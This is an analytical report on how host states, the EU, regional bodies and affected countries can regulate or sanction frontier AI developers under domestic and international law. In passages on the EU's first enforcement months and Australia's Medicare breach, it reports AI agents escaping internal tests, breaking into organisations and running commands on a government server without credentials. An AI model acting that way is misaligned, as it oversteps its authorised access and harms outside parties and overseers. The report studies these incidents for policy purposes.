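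Even a host with no such stake has to consider that a developer that finds it too strict can put its next site in a neighbouring country. Each Gulf state, for example, is building its own AI infrastructure. Hosts also need specialists to judge what they find. The UAE is better placed than most, having had a university devoted to AI since 2019, but a small country's experts are likely to work for, or hope to work for, the companies that need inspecting.

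### Ireland and the firms it attracted

Ireland is an example of these pressures. Meta, Google, TikTok and other technology companies put their European headquarters there, and ten companies have paid more than half of the country's corporation tax in recent years. Under the EU's data protection law, in force since May 2018, cross-border cases against a company are led by the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore became the lead regulator for much of the industry.

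Ireland's Data Protection Commission was slow, and the penalties it proposed were low. Campaigners complained about Facebook the day the GDPR took effect, and the final decision came more than four and a half years later, in January 2023. The commission had proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, but other European regulators objected and the final fine was €210 million. In an earlier case against WhatsApp, it had proposed €30 million to €50 million, and their objections raised the fine to €225 million. In both cases, regulators in countries with less tax revenue at stake thought the proposed fine was several times too small. This doesn't prove that tax revenue made the commission lenient, because the cases were complicated and the companies had excellent lawyers.

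Ireland has been much firmer about electricity. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and in 2022 the grid operator indicated that it would accept no new ones around Dublin until 2028. A power shortage would have hurt Irish households, whereas most of the people whose data Facebook misused lived elsewhere. A state that hosts AI data centres may likewise respond faster to the threat of blackouts than to a model that endangers people abroad.

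### Inspecting other countries' ships

Shipping offers a more encouraging precedent. Many owners register their ships in countries that do little to police them, so the countries where the ships call have taken on much of the enforcement. Under port state control, inspectors board a foreign ship, check its certificates and condition against international treaties, and can hold it in port until the owner repairs serious defects. They apply the same standards to ships from countries that never joined the treaties.

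European coastal states and Canada coordinate their ship inspections through the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding. In recent years its members have carried out about 17,000 inspections a year and detained the ship in about 4% of them. Members share the results, so inspectors at one port can see what inspectors at another found. Under the EU's 2009 directive, ships with poorly rated flags face a ban from the region's ports after a third detention within three years. The first ban lasts at least three months.

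Some of this would carry over to AI. A host, like a port, can inspect foreign property on its own territory even if the home state objects. Hosts could also share their findings, so that a developer expelled from one country would not be accepted by the next. This might work with only a few hosts. The know-your-customer proposal estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts, then enough for a large training run. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone is 200 megawatts, and far fewer places can supply that much power.

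States that host data centres could adapt port state control to large training runs, which need many chips in one place for weeks or months, but it would do little about a finished model. A ship has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, while a developer can serve a model to users in one country from machines in another. If the host state shuts down those machines, the developer can run a copy of the model elsewhere. Port inspectors also have decades of agreed standards for hulls, lifeboats and crews, while AI inspectors have no comparable treaty to apply.

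### Putting the chips in someone else's country

The parties to a treaty could choose which countries host the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap AI training. In its notes on withdrawal, the paper mentions moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where it "could be confiscated or destroyed if a party withdrew from the agreement".

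The draft doesn't adopt third-country siting. It requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. That depends on the cooperation of a government that has already decided to leave. Third-country siting would avoid this problem because the host country would already have the chips.

A suitable host would be difficult to find. It would have to be independent of both powers, which rules out the UAE, since it fought alongside the United States against Iran. It would also need to protect the site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE is replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target. But Scher and colleagues want chips in few enough places for inspectors to monitor, and dispersal would make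 that harder. If the host confiscated the chips instead of destroying them, the other parties would have to trust it not to use them. The departing state would probably also have copies of its models at home, so losing the chips abroad would stop it only if it had too few chips left to continue training.

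## How far can a regional body such as the European Union go?

The European Union has more power to act for its member states than any other regional body. It can make laws that bind companies directly, and its executive, the European Commission, can fine them without going to court first. The EU AI Act leaves enforcement against developers of general-purpose models to the Commission, which acts through its AI Office. This prevents a single country with tax revenue at stake from delaying a case, a problem seen in the Irish data protection cases.

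For most frontier developers, the EU is a market of about 450 million people, but their directors, engineers and chips are mostly in the United States or China. The few exceptions include France's Mistral.

### From questions to a recall

The act's safety duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers range from requesting information to taking a model off the market.

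The European Commission will usually start by requesting information. *Article 91*, on the Commission's AI Act site, lets it demand the documents that the act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its demand, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers aren't enough, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets them test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, their access can include the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs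 of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could watch the tests and might learn how to pass them.

Article 93 lets the Commission give developers orders, termed "requests" in the text. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but these deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. The safety duties are in Article 55, which Article 93 doesn't mention. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can order a particular safety fix. The clause on withdrawing a model has no such condition, which is odd because withdrawal is the harsher measure.

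A developer can try to avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the case, but can reopen it if the developer breaks the commitment. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. Settling this way avoids years of litigation, but it lets the developer write the first draft of its own obligations.

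Article 101 sets the fines at up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the act's rules, withholding information, ignoring an order and denying access to a model. Christoph puts the maximum for refusing to cooperate at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures appear in Article 99, which applies to companies that mislead national authorities. If refusing inspection carried only a third of the penalty for breaking the rules, a developer with something to hide would gain from refusing.

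At a turnover of €500 million, 3% of turnover equals €15 million, so the €15 million figure matters only for developers smaller than that. Because of it, a laboratory with no revenue can still face a substantial fine, unlike under California's SB 53. For Alphabet, Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion. It is doubtful that even a fine that large would deter a company that expects to earn far more from its next model.

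Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings and can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. This procedure is fair to the developer but would be far too slow for a model that was already doing damage. The implementing regulation therefore allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence points to a breach. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a developer would probably argue in court that the Commission can't give itself this power in a procedural regulation.

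### Why the rules bind a company in California

The act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model is put on the market when it is first made available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product. A model that a company uses only internally can also count, if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market, so the Commission has someone to contact. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

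All of this is consistent with the rule in the *Lotus* judgment, because the EU regulates sales and collects fines on its own territory. National courts enforce the Commission's fines under the EU's founding treaties, so they can take the money from a developer's European bank accounts or subsidiaries. If a developer had no assets in Europe, the Commission would have to ask a foreign court for help, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect other governments' penalties.

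The European Commission can force a developer to withdraw a model only from the EU market. If it ordered OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model, OpenAI would have to block its European users, but it could go on training a successor in Texas and selling the old model in Japan. The Commission could demand remote access to the machines in Texas and fine the company for refusing, but its officials couldn't enter the building or shut the machines down without American consent.

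A market ban can still influence training indirectly. Fixing a safety problem once for every customer is often cheaper than building a separate European model, so a European rule may also protect people in Brazil or India. This depends on the kind of fix. A developer that trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons will probably keep that change everywhere, but it can easily apply a filter or a usage limit to European accounts alone. A developer can also leave the European market or hold products back from it, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its multimodal models, citing uncertainty about European rules.

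A developer that sells nothing in Europe would lose no sales if it were barred from the European market. The act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A secret government project to build a dangerous model, perhaps the most worrying case, would be outside the Commission's reach for both reasons.

If the data centre is in Europe, the member state where it stands has all the powers of a host state. Member states also control Europe's strongest means of restricting the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government, rather than the Commission, decides whether to license exports of those machines. An EU effort to incapacitate a foreign developer would therefore need the agreement of national governments.

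### The first four months

The AI Office's first tool is informal "technical compliance dialogues", with formal powers for cases where these fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests.

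The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler is probably well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered safety and security. Another was about compliance with copyright rules and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

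The safety questions covered much of what an inspector would want to know. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on reporting by the news site Euractiv, listed questions about how the company protects the model from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators get, what the company does about their recommendations, and how it monitors use after release.

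In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said three days later that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

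In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the act requires. California held that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold, so the European reporting duty seems to have covered something that California's did not. But she also said the office had no overall picture, had learned of some incidents from the press, and believed that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

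The replies to the Commission's requests arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. It has announced no fine, evaluation or withdrawal order under these powers.

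Proceedings would have to settle whether the act covers accidents during internal testing. It exempts some research and development done before a model goes on sale, and the agents escaped during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess possible systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That seems the better reading for a model already on sale in Europe, since a duty to assess the risks of development would mean little if it began only after development ended. The argument is weaker for a model that the company hasn't released and may never sell in Europe.

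Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has to establish which model was involved before it can determine which duties applied.

### Forty people to check the frontier

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They have to follow every frontier developer that sells in Europe, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released new models every few months.

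Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the size of the current safety unit, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was already expanding in July.

The European Commission can also draw on outside expertise. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it and can alert it to a systemic risk, and in July it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The same announcement introduced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for evaluations so that it needn't rely on what developers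 tell it, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. It needs them because European officials had to wait months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Officials have since gained the power to demand access, but a developer can still overwhelm a small team with documents.

### How fast Brussels has moved before

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest precedent, since it also puts the Commission in charge of cases against the largest companies. Those companies' main duties under the act began in August 2023. On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. It published preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed its first fine under the act, of €120 million, on 5 December 2025. The fine covered X's misleading blue ticks, its poor archive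 of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers seeking data. The Commission had not yet decided the more serious part of the case, about illegal content.

That took almost two years, even though anyone with an X account could partly observe the breaches. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would reach a decision around the end of 2028. By then the model at issue would be obsolete. The case could still force the company to change how it tests later models, unless the company had already done so for other reasons.

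The Commission can move much faster when it threatens to suspend something. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users in vouchers for watching videos. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it might suspend the rewards because they could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok withdrew them two days later, and in August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission closed it by making TikTok's promise not to bring them back binding.

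The TikTok case is probably the best precedent for dealing with a dangerous AI release, but TikTok gave up only a minor feature in two countries. A developer facing the loss of its main product across the EU would have more reason to fight, and business customers who had built services on its model would side with it. The AI Office is also less well equipped than the officials who ran the platform cases, who, according to Christoph, had a larger staff and years of experience with competition law.

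### Threats from Washington

The Trump administration regards European digital enforcement as an attack on American companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation. After the Commission fined X that December, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, including Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant platforms, and Trump responded by threatening tariffs, according to Stan.

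The threats haven't stopped enforcement. The Commission sent its first AI requests, some of them to American developers, within weeks of the July threat. In September Google changed its search results in Europe to stop favouring its own services, etailment reported.

American pressure may have affected the timing and size of the fines. In 2025 the Commission held back the Google fine for several days while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars, according to press reports. The fines have also been small compared with what the law allows. The Digital Markets Act permits fines of up to 10% of turnover, which for Alphabet would be more than €30 billion on Christoph's figures, so €890 million is less than 3% of the maximum. But regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum, and these might have been just as low under a friendlier American president.

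In July, the EU also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. American pressure can't fully explain the delay, because many European companies wanted it too. The law firm WSGR pointed out that the delay did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

A formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a harder test. If the US responded with a tariff, it would hurt German carmakers and Italian food producers, who have no part in the dispute, and they would complain to their own governments. The Commission decides AI cases itself, but it needs those governments for nearly everything else it does. It is more likely to persist with a case over an obvious danger to Europeans than over missing paperwork. It might also find allies in California and Florida, which are pursuing OpenAI themselves.

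### Could ASEAN or the African Union do the same?

The European Union's position depends on its rich market and its authority to make law for that market. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union serve more people, but their markets are poorer and they have less authority to make law for them.

| | European Union | ASEAN | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 27 | 11 | 55 |
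| Population | 450 million | 690 million | 1.5 billion |
| Yearly output | $20 trillion | $4 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Can fine a foreign AI developer | Yes | No | No |
| Main text on AI | AI Act, binding | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, voluntary | Continental AI Strategy, no duties for companies |

ASEAN's lack of legal power is a bigger obstacle than the size of its market, because $4 trillion is still large enough to matter to a company that wants users everywhere. ASEAN decides by consensus, its charter commits members not to interfere in each other's affairs, and it has no equivalent of the European Commission. A member that hosted a developer's data centres and wanted to keep them could block any joint measure.

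Individual members of a regional body can act without waiting for the others. In January 2026 two ASEAN members, Indonesia and Malaysia, temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to create sexual images of real women and children. They acted within days, far faster than a European case normally moves, and Malaysia lifted its block later that month after X had added safeguards. Without creating a new regulator, ASEAN could build on this by agreeing that a ban in one member state would prompt a review in all the others.

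The African Union can impose sanctions on member states that ignore its decisions, but it has no power to fine a company for breaking an AI rule. Treaties among its members also take time, and the convention on cybersecurity and data protection it adopted in 2014 took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, a smaller organisation with 21 members, is a better starting point because it has run a competition authority since 2013 that reviews mergers and can fine companies. Its members have already accepted a regional regulator with power over private firms, but its markets are small and most frontier developers have few assets there to seize.

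Either organisation could also rely on work done in Europe. If the Commission found that a model was unsafe and published its reasons, a regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta could act on the finding without running its own tests. Confidentiality rules would limit how much of the evidence the Commission could share.

### When the Security Council has to approve

On its own authority, a regional body can go no further than fines and market bans against a company abroad. If it wanted to use force, Article 53 of the UN Charter would apply, which provides that "no enforcement action shall be taken" by regional agencies without the authorisation of the Security Council. In the Charter, "enforcement action" means coercion against a state, a much narrower meaning than in ordinary discussions of regulation.

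A fine on OpenAI under the AI Act applies the EU's own law to a company that does business there, so it isn't enforcement action in this sense. The same is true of a withdrawal order, even if the company's home state objects strongly.

Article 53 of the UN Charter clearly covers armed force. The African Union would need the Security Council's approval to bomb a data centre in a country that hadn't consented, and the EU would need it to blockade such a country. The African Union's founding treaty gives it a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but AI isn't on that list, and lawyers disagree about whether the right can override Article 53 in any case. A regional force invited by the host government would not need approval under Article 53. Article 51 also allows states to defend themselves together against an armed attack without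 waiting for the Security Council.

The wording is less clear on whether economic sanctions against a state need the Security Council's authorisation, but practice has largely settled that they do not. When the Organization of American States imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic in 1960, the Soviet Union argued that they needed authorisation, but the Council only took note of them. The EU has since imposed many sanctions of its own, including on Russia, which could have vetoed any authorisation. A regional body could therefore probably restrict trade with a country that sheltered a dangerous AI project, provided it respected its other obligations, such as trade treaties.

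Covert sabotage is the hardest to classify. A cyberattack that destroyed a data centre's cooling system would closely resemble armed force, while one that only deleted a file might not reach that level, though it could still violate the host state's sovereignty.

The authorisation requirement would be hardest to meet for action against the United States or China, the main home states of AI developers, because each can veto a Security Council resolution. Regional bodies have sometimes acted before going to the Council. West African states sent troops into Liberia in 1990 without its authorisation, and it later commended their efforts, but in that case no permanent member was determined to keep the troops out.

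## What can neighbouring and other affected countries do?

A developer can do serious harm in a country that has no authority over the developer's staff, offices or machines. Australia was in roughly this position in 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government website.

### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then obtained non-public files from the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In one of the emails, OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent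 had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code sent ordinary visitors to a guest page that needed no password. But his article appeared before OpenAI's email became public. According to the email, the agent read internal program files and created a test file on the server, which goes well beyond reading an open page.

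Australia could do nothing about the breach in June because nobody there had noticed it. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but OpenAI didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that takes security tips from the public. Australia was responsible for some of the delay after that, since Services Australia's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours and the prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after it was sent. At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

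Once it knew, the Australian government could investigate its own servers and complain to OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and made it public on 24 September. A taskforce review and a forensic investigation began, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI held most of the evidence about why the agent behaved as it did, and Australia had no power to search the company's offices in San Francisco. Australian police could have sought American help through the two countries' treaty on criminal evidence, but they had no case to support a request. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a news aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards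 and criminal penalties*.

There may have been no crime to report. Australia's Criminal Code covers some hacking from abroad, but a prosecutor pursuing the basic offence of unauthorised access must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. In September, government sources thought the company had probably broken no law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relayed a report by Australia's public broadcaster. Albanese did not answer directly when asked about this in November.

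On 10 November he announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator and legislate mandatory standards. He also accepted all 18 recommendations of the taskforce's review. One of them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and don't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would then have to show only that the company's precautions were inadequate, without having to prove intent.

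The government has not yet published the standards. In September an assistant minister expected a bill before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce it in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The announcement included no draft law, start date or definition of which companies it would cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee has since published 46 recommendations, but in December they were still only advice, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). For now, if another agent breaks into an Australian website, its developer can still decide whether to tell the government.

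The planned powers depend on Australia's value as a market. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the standards would bind frontier companies that want to operate in the country, so the final sanction is presumably the loss of Australian customers. The committee had also suggested using Australia's appeal as a place to train models. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported its October advice that companies should be allowed to train new models in the country only if security agencies get early access to them. A poor country with few paying users and no data centres could pass the same law after the same breach, but OpenAI would have much less reason to obey it.

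Australia also has to decide how severely to treat a company that reports its own breach. The committee wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on what a company is required to report about an incident, though regulators could still investigate independently. This seems sensible for a country that learned of the breach only from the company responsible. It would be too generous if it also protected a developer that withheld the information for a month, as OpenAI did.

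### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Australia could also have complained to the United States. International law requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that makes a proper effort doesn't break it, even if the harm happens.

The classic case is *Trail Smelter*, in which sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal set limits on how the smelter could operate.

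In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) about a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan bank of the river between the two countries. The court said due diligence requires states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina and negotiate before approving the mill. But Argentina hadn't proved harmful pollution, and the court refused to order the mill's removal. A country that complains about a foreign AI project could likewise win on procedure without getting the project stopped.

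The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is the most useful of the three for AI. The court applied the duty to a harm that comes from every country and crosses every border. It described the standard of diligence as stringent and held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but governments and courts take them seriously.

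All three cases concern the environment, and states disagree about whether the same duty applies to computers. France and Germany say that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for cyber operations that violate other states' rights. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on cross-border harm cover only activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences". They might cover a model that shut down a hospital's ventilators, but probably not one that copied a few statistical files.

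Australia's claim over the Medicare portal would have been weak in any case. *Trail Smelter* required serious consequences, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. The American government also had little reason to expect the breach in June, because the attack on Hugging Face came a month later and OpenAI didn't discover the Australian incident until August. The next victim will have a better argument, because the American government now knows that agents can escape from internal tests.

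Some lawyers think the duty extends to harm that hasn't happened yet. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must already regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It relies on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse delay when the damage could be irreversible. The climate opinion gives this argument some support, since the court treated precaution as part of due diligence. But the science of climate change is far more settled than any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Human rights treaties also mainly oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, so a Kenyan would struggle to use one against the United States.

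### Why a company's act is not its government's act

A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does on its territory. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, another 2001 text by the International Law Commission. They are not a treaty, but courts regard much of them as customary law. Under the Articles, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

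The test for control is hard to meet. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for all their abuses, because it did not have effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Buying a developer's models for the armed forces, or subsidising its data centres, falls far short of effective control. But if an army or intelligence service runs a project itself, the project's acts are the state's acts.

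For most developers, the affected state has to argue that the home or host state failed to meet its own obligations. The ICJ accepted this kind of claim in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors had died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The court also allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania had exclusive control of the area. An affected state could use the same argument if the logs it needed were in a foreign data centre that it couldn't enter.

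An affected state would also need a court that can hear its claim. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and the People's Republic of China has never given any. *Trail Smelter* went ahead because Canada and the United States had agreed to arbitrate, and *Pulp Mills* because a treaty about the river gave the court jurisdiction. No comparable treaty on AI exists, so an affected state would probably have to make its case through diplomacy.

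### Who may complain, and who may retaliate

The Articles distinguish between a state that a breach has injured and one that has only a shared interest in compliance.

| | Injured state (Article 42) | Other state (Article 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for a complaint | The responsible state owed it the duty individually, or the breach affected it specially | The duty protects a collective interest of a group it belongs to, or all states have an interest in it |
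| Can demand an end to the breach | Yes | Yes |
| Can demand compensation | Yes | Only on behalf of the injured state or other victims |
| Can take countermeasures | Yes | Disputed |

A countermeasure is a response that would be unlawful if the other side had not breached its duty first. If the United States had breached its duty to Australia, for example, Australia might suspend a tariff concession that a treaty requires it to give American goods. Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions. Australia would first have to call on the United States to comply, then announce the measure and offer to negotiate, although it could skip the last two steps in an emergency. The measure would have to be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and Australia would have to end it once the United States complied. No countermeasure may involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

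Much of what an affected state might want to do is lawful without being justified as a countermeasure. It can refuse visas, stop buying a company's products for its own ministries, or ban a model from its market if no treaty says otherwise. Countermeasures matter when a treaty forbids the action, but they are risky because the state taking one decides for itself that there has been a breach. If a tribunal later finds there was none, that state has itself broken the law.

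A countermeasure must also be directed at the responsible state, while the affected state's dispute is mainly with a company. Mexico faced this problem when it taxed soft drinks containing corn syrup and defended the tax as a countermeasure in a sugar dispute with the United States. American companies sued under the investment chapter of the North American trade agreement. One tribunal accepted that a countermeasure could be a defence against investors' claims, but rejected Mexico's as disproportionate. Two others held that a countermeasure couldn't be a defence against such claims. A government that took over a developer's local data centre would face the same uncertainty.

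### Can countries that were not harmed join in?

Article 54 leaves open whether states not injured by a breach can take countermeasures. It preserves their right to take "lawful measures" without saying whether those include countermeasures. An earlier draft would have allowed them, but many governments objected, and in 2001 the commission concluded that state practice was too sparse to establish a right.

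Small states have the most to gain from a right for other states to join in countermeasures. If a superpower negligently let one of its developers wreck Estonia's banks, Estonia could hardly retaliate strongly enough on its own to change the superpower's behaviour. Estonia's president made this argument about cyberattacks in 2019, saying that other states could join in countermeasures to support the injured one. France took the opposite view the same year.

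The objection is that powerful countries would use the right most. A government could declare a rival's AI industry unsafe, claim to be acting for the whole world and break its own trade commitments, with no court to check the claim. The United States already regards European fines as attacks on its companies, and it would surely regard joint action by a dozen uninjured countries the same way.

State practice has changed since 2001. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments that it had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves, and many lawyers think that only a right to third-party countermeasures can justify this. But an invasion breaks one of the best-established rules of international law. The ICJ has held that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate, but no court has said anything similar about AI. An uninjured country that broke a treaty over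 another state's poor supervision of a laboratory would have a weak legal case, and would do better to use measures that are lawful anyway.

### The plea of necessity

Unlike a countermeasure, a plea of necessity under Article 25 doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and if the breach doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation. It can't rely on the plea if it contributed to the danger, and it may still have to pay for the damage. Like countermeasures, necessity can't excuse a breach of the ban on aggression.

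Courts rarely accept a plea of necessity. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a dam project on the Danube, but abandoned its part because it feared for its water supply and the river's ecology, and then pleaded necessity. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. But the court added that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain enough.

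This test is hard to apply to AI because experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and a state that waited for them to agree might be too late to prevent it. The plea would work better in a narrower emergency. If a foreign model was attacking a country's power grid and the developer didn't respond, the government could block the company's network traffic, even if a trade agreement guaranteed access. The plea might fail, though, if the government had left the grid badly protected. Australia had a similar problem because its own agency had missed the intrusion on an ageing portal.

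### Does being next door matter?

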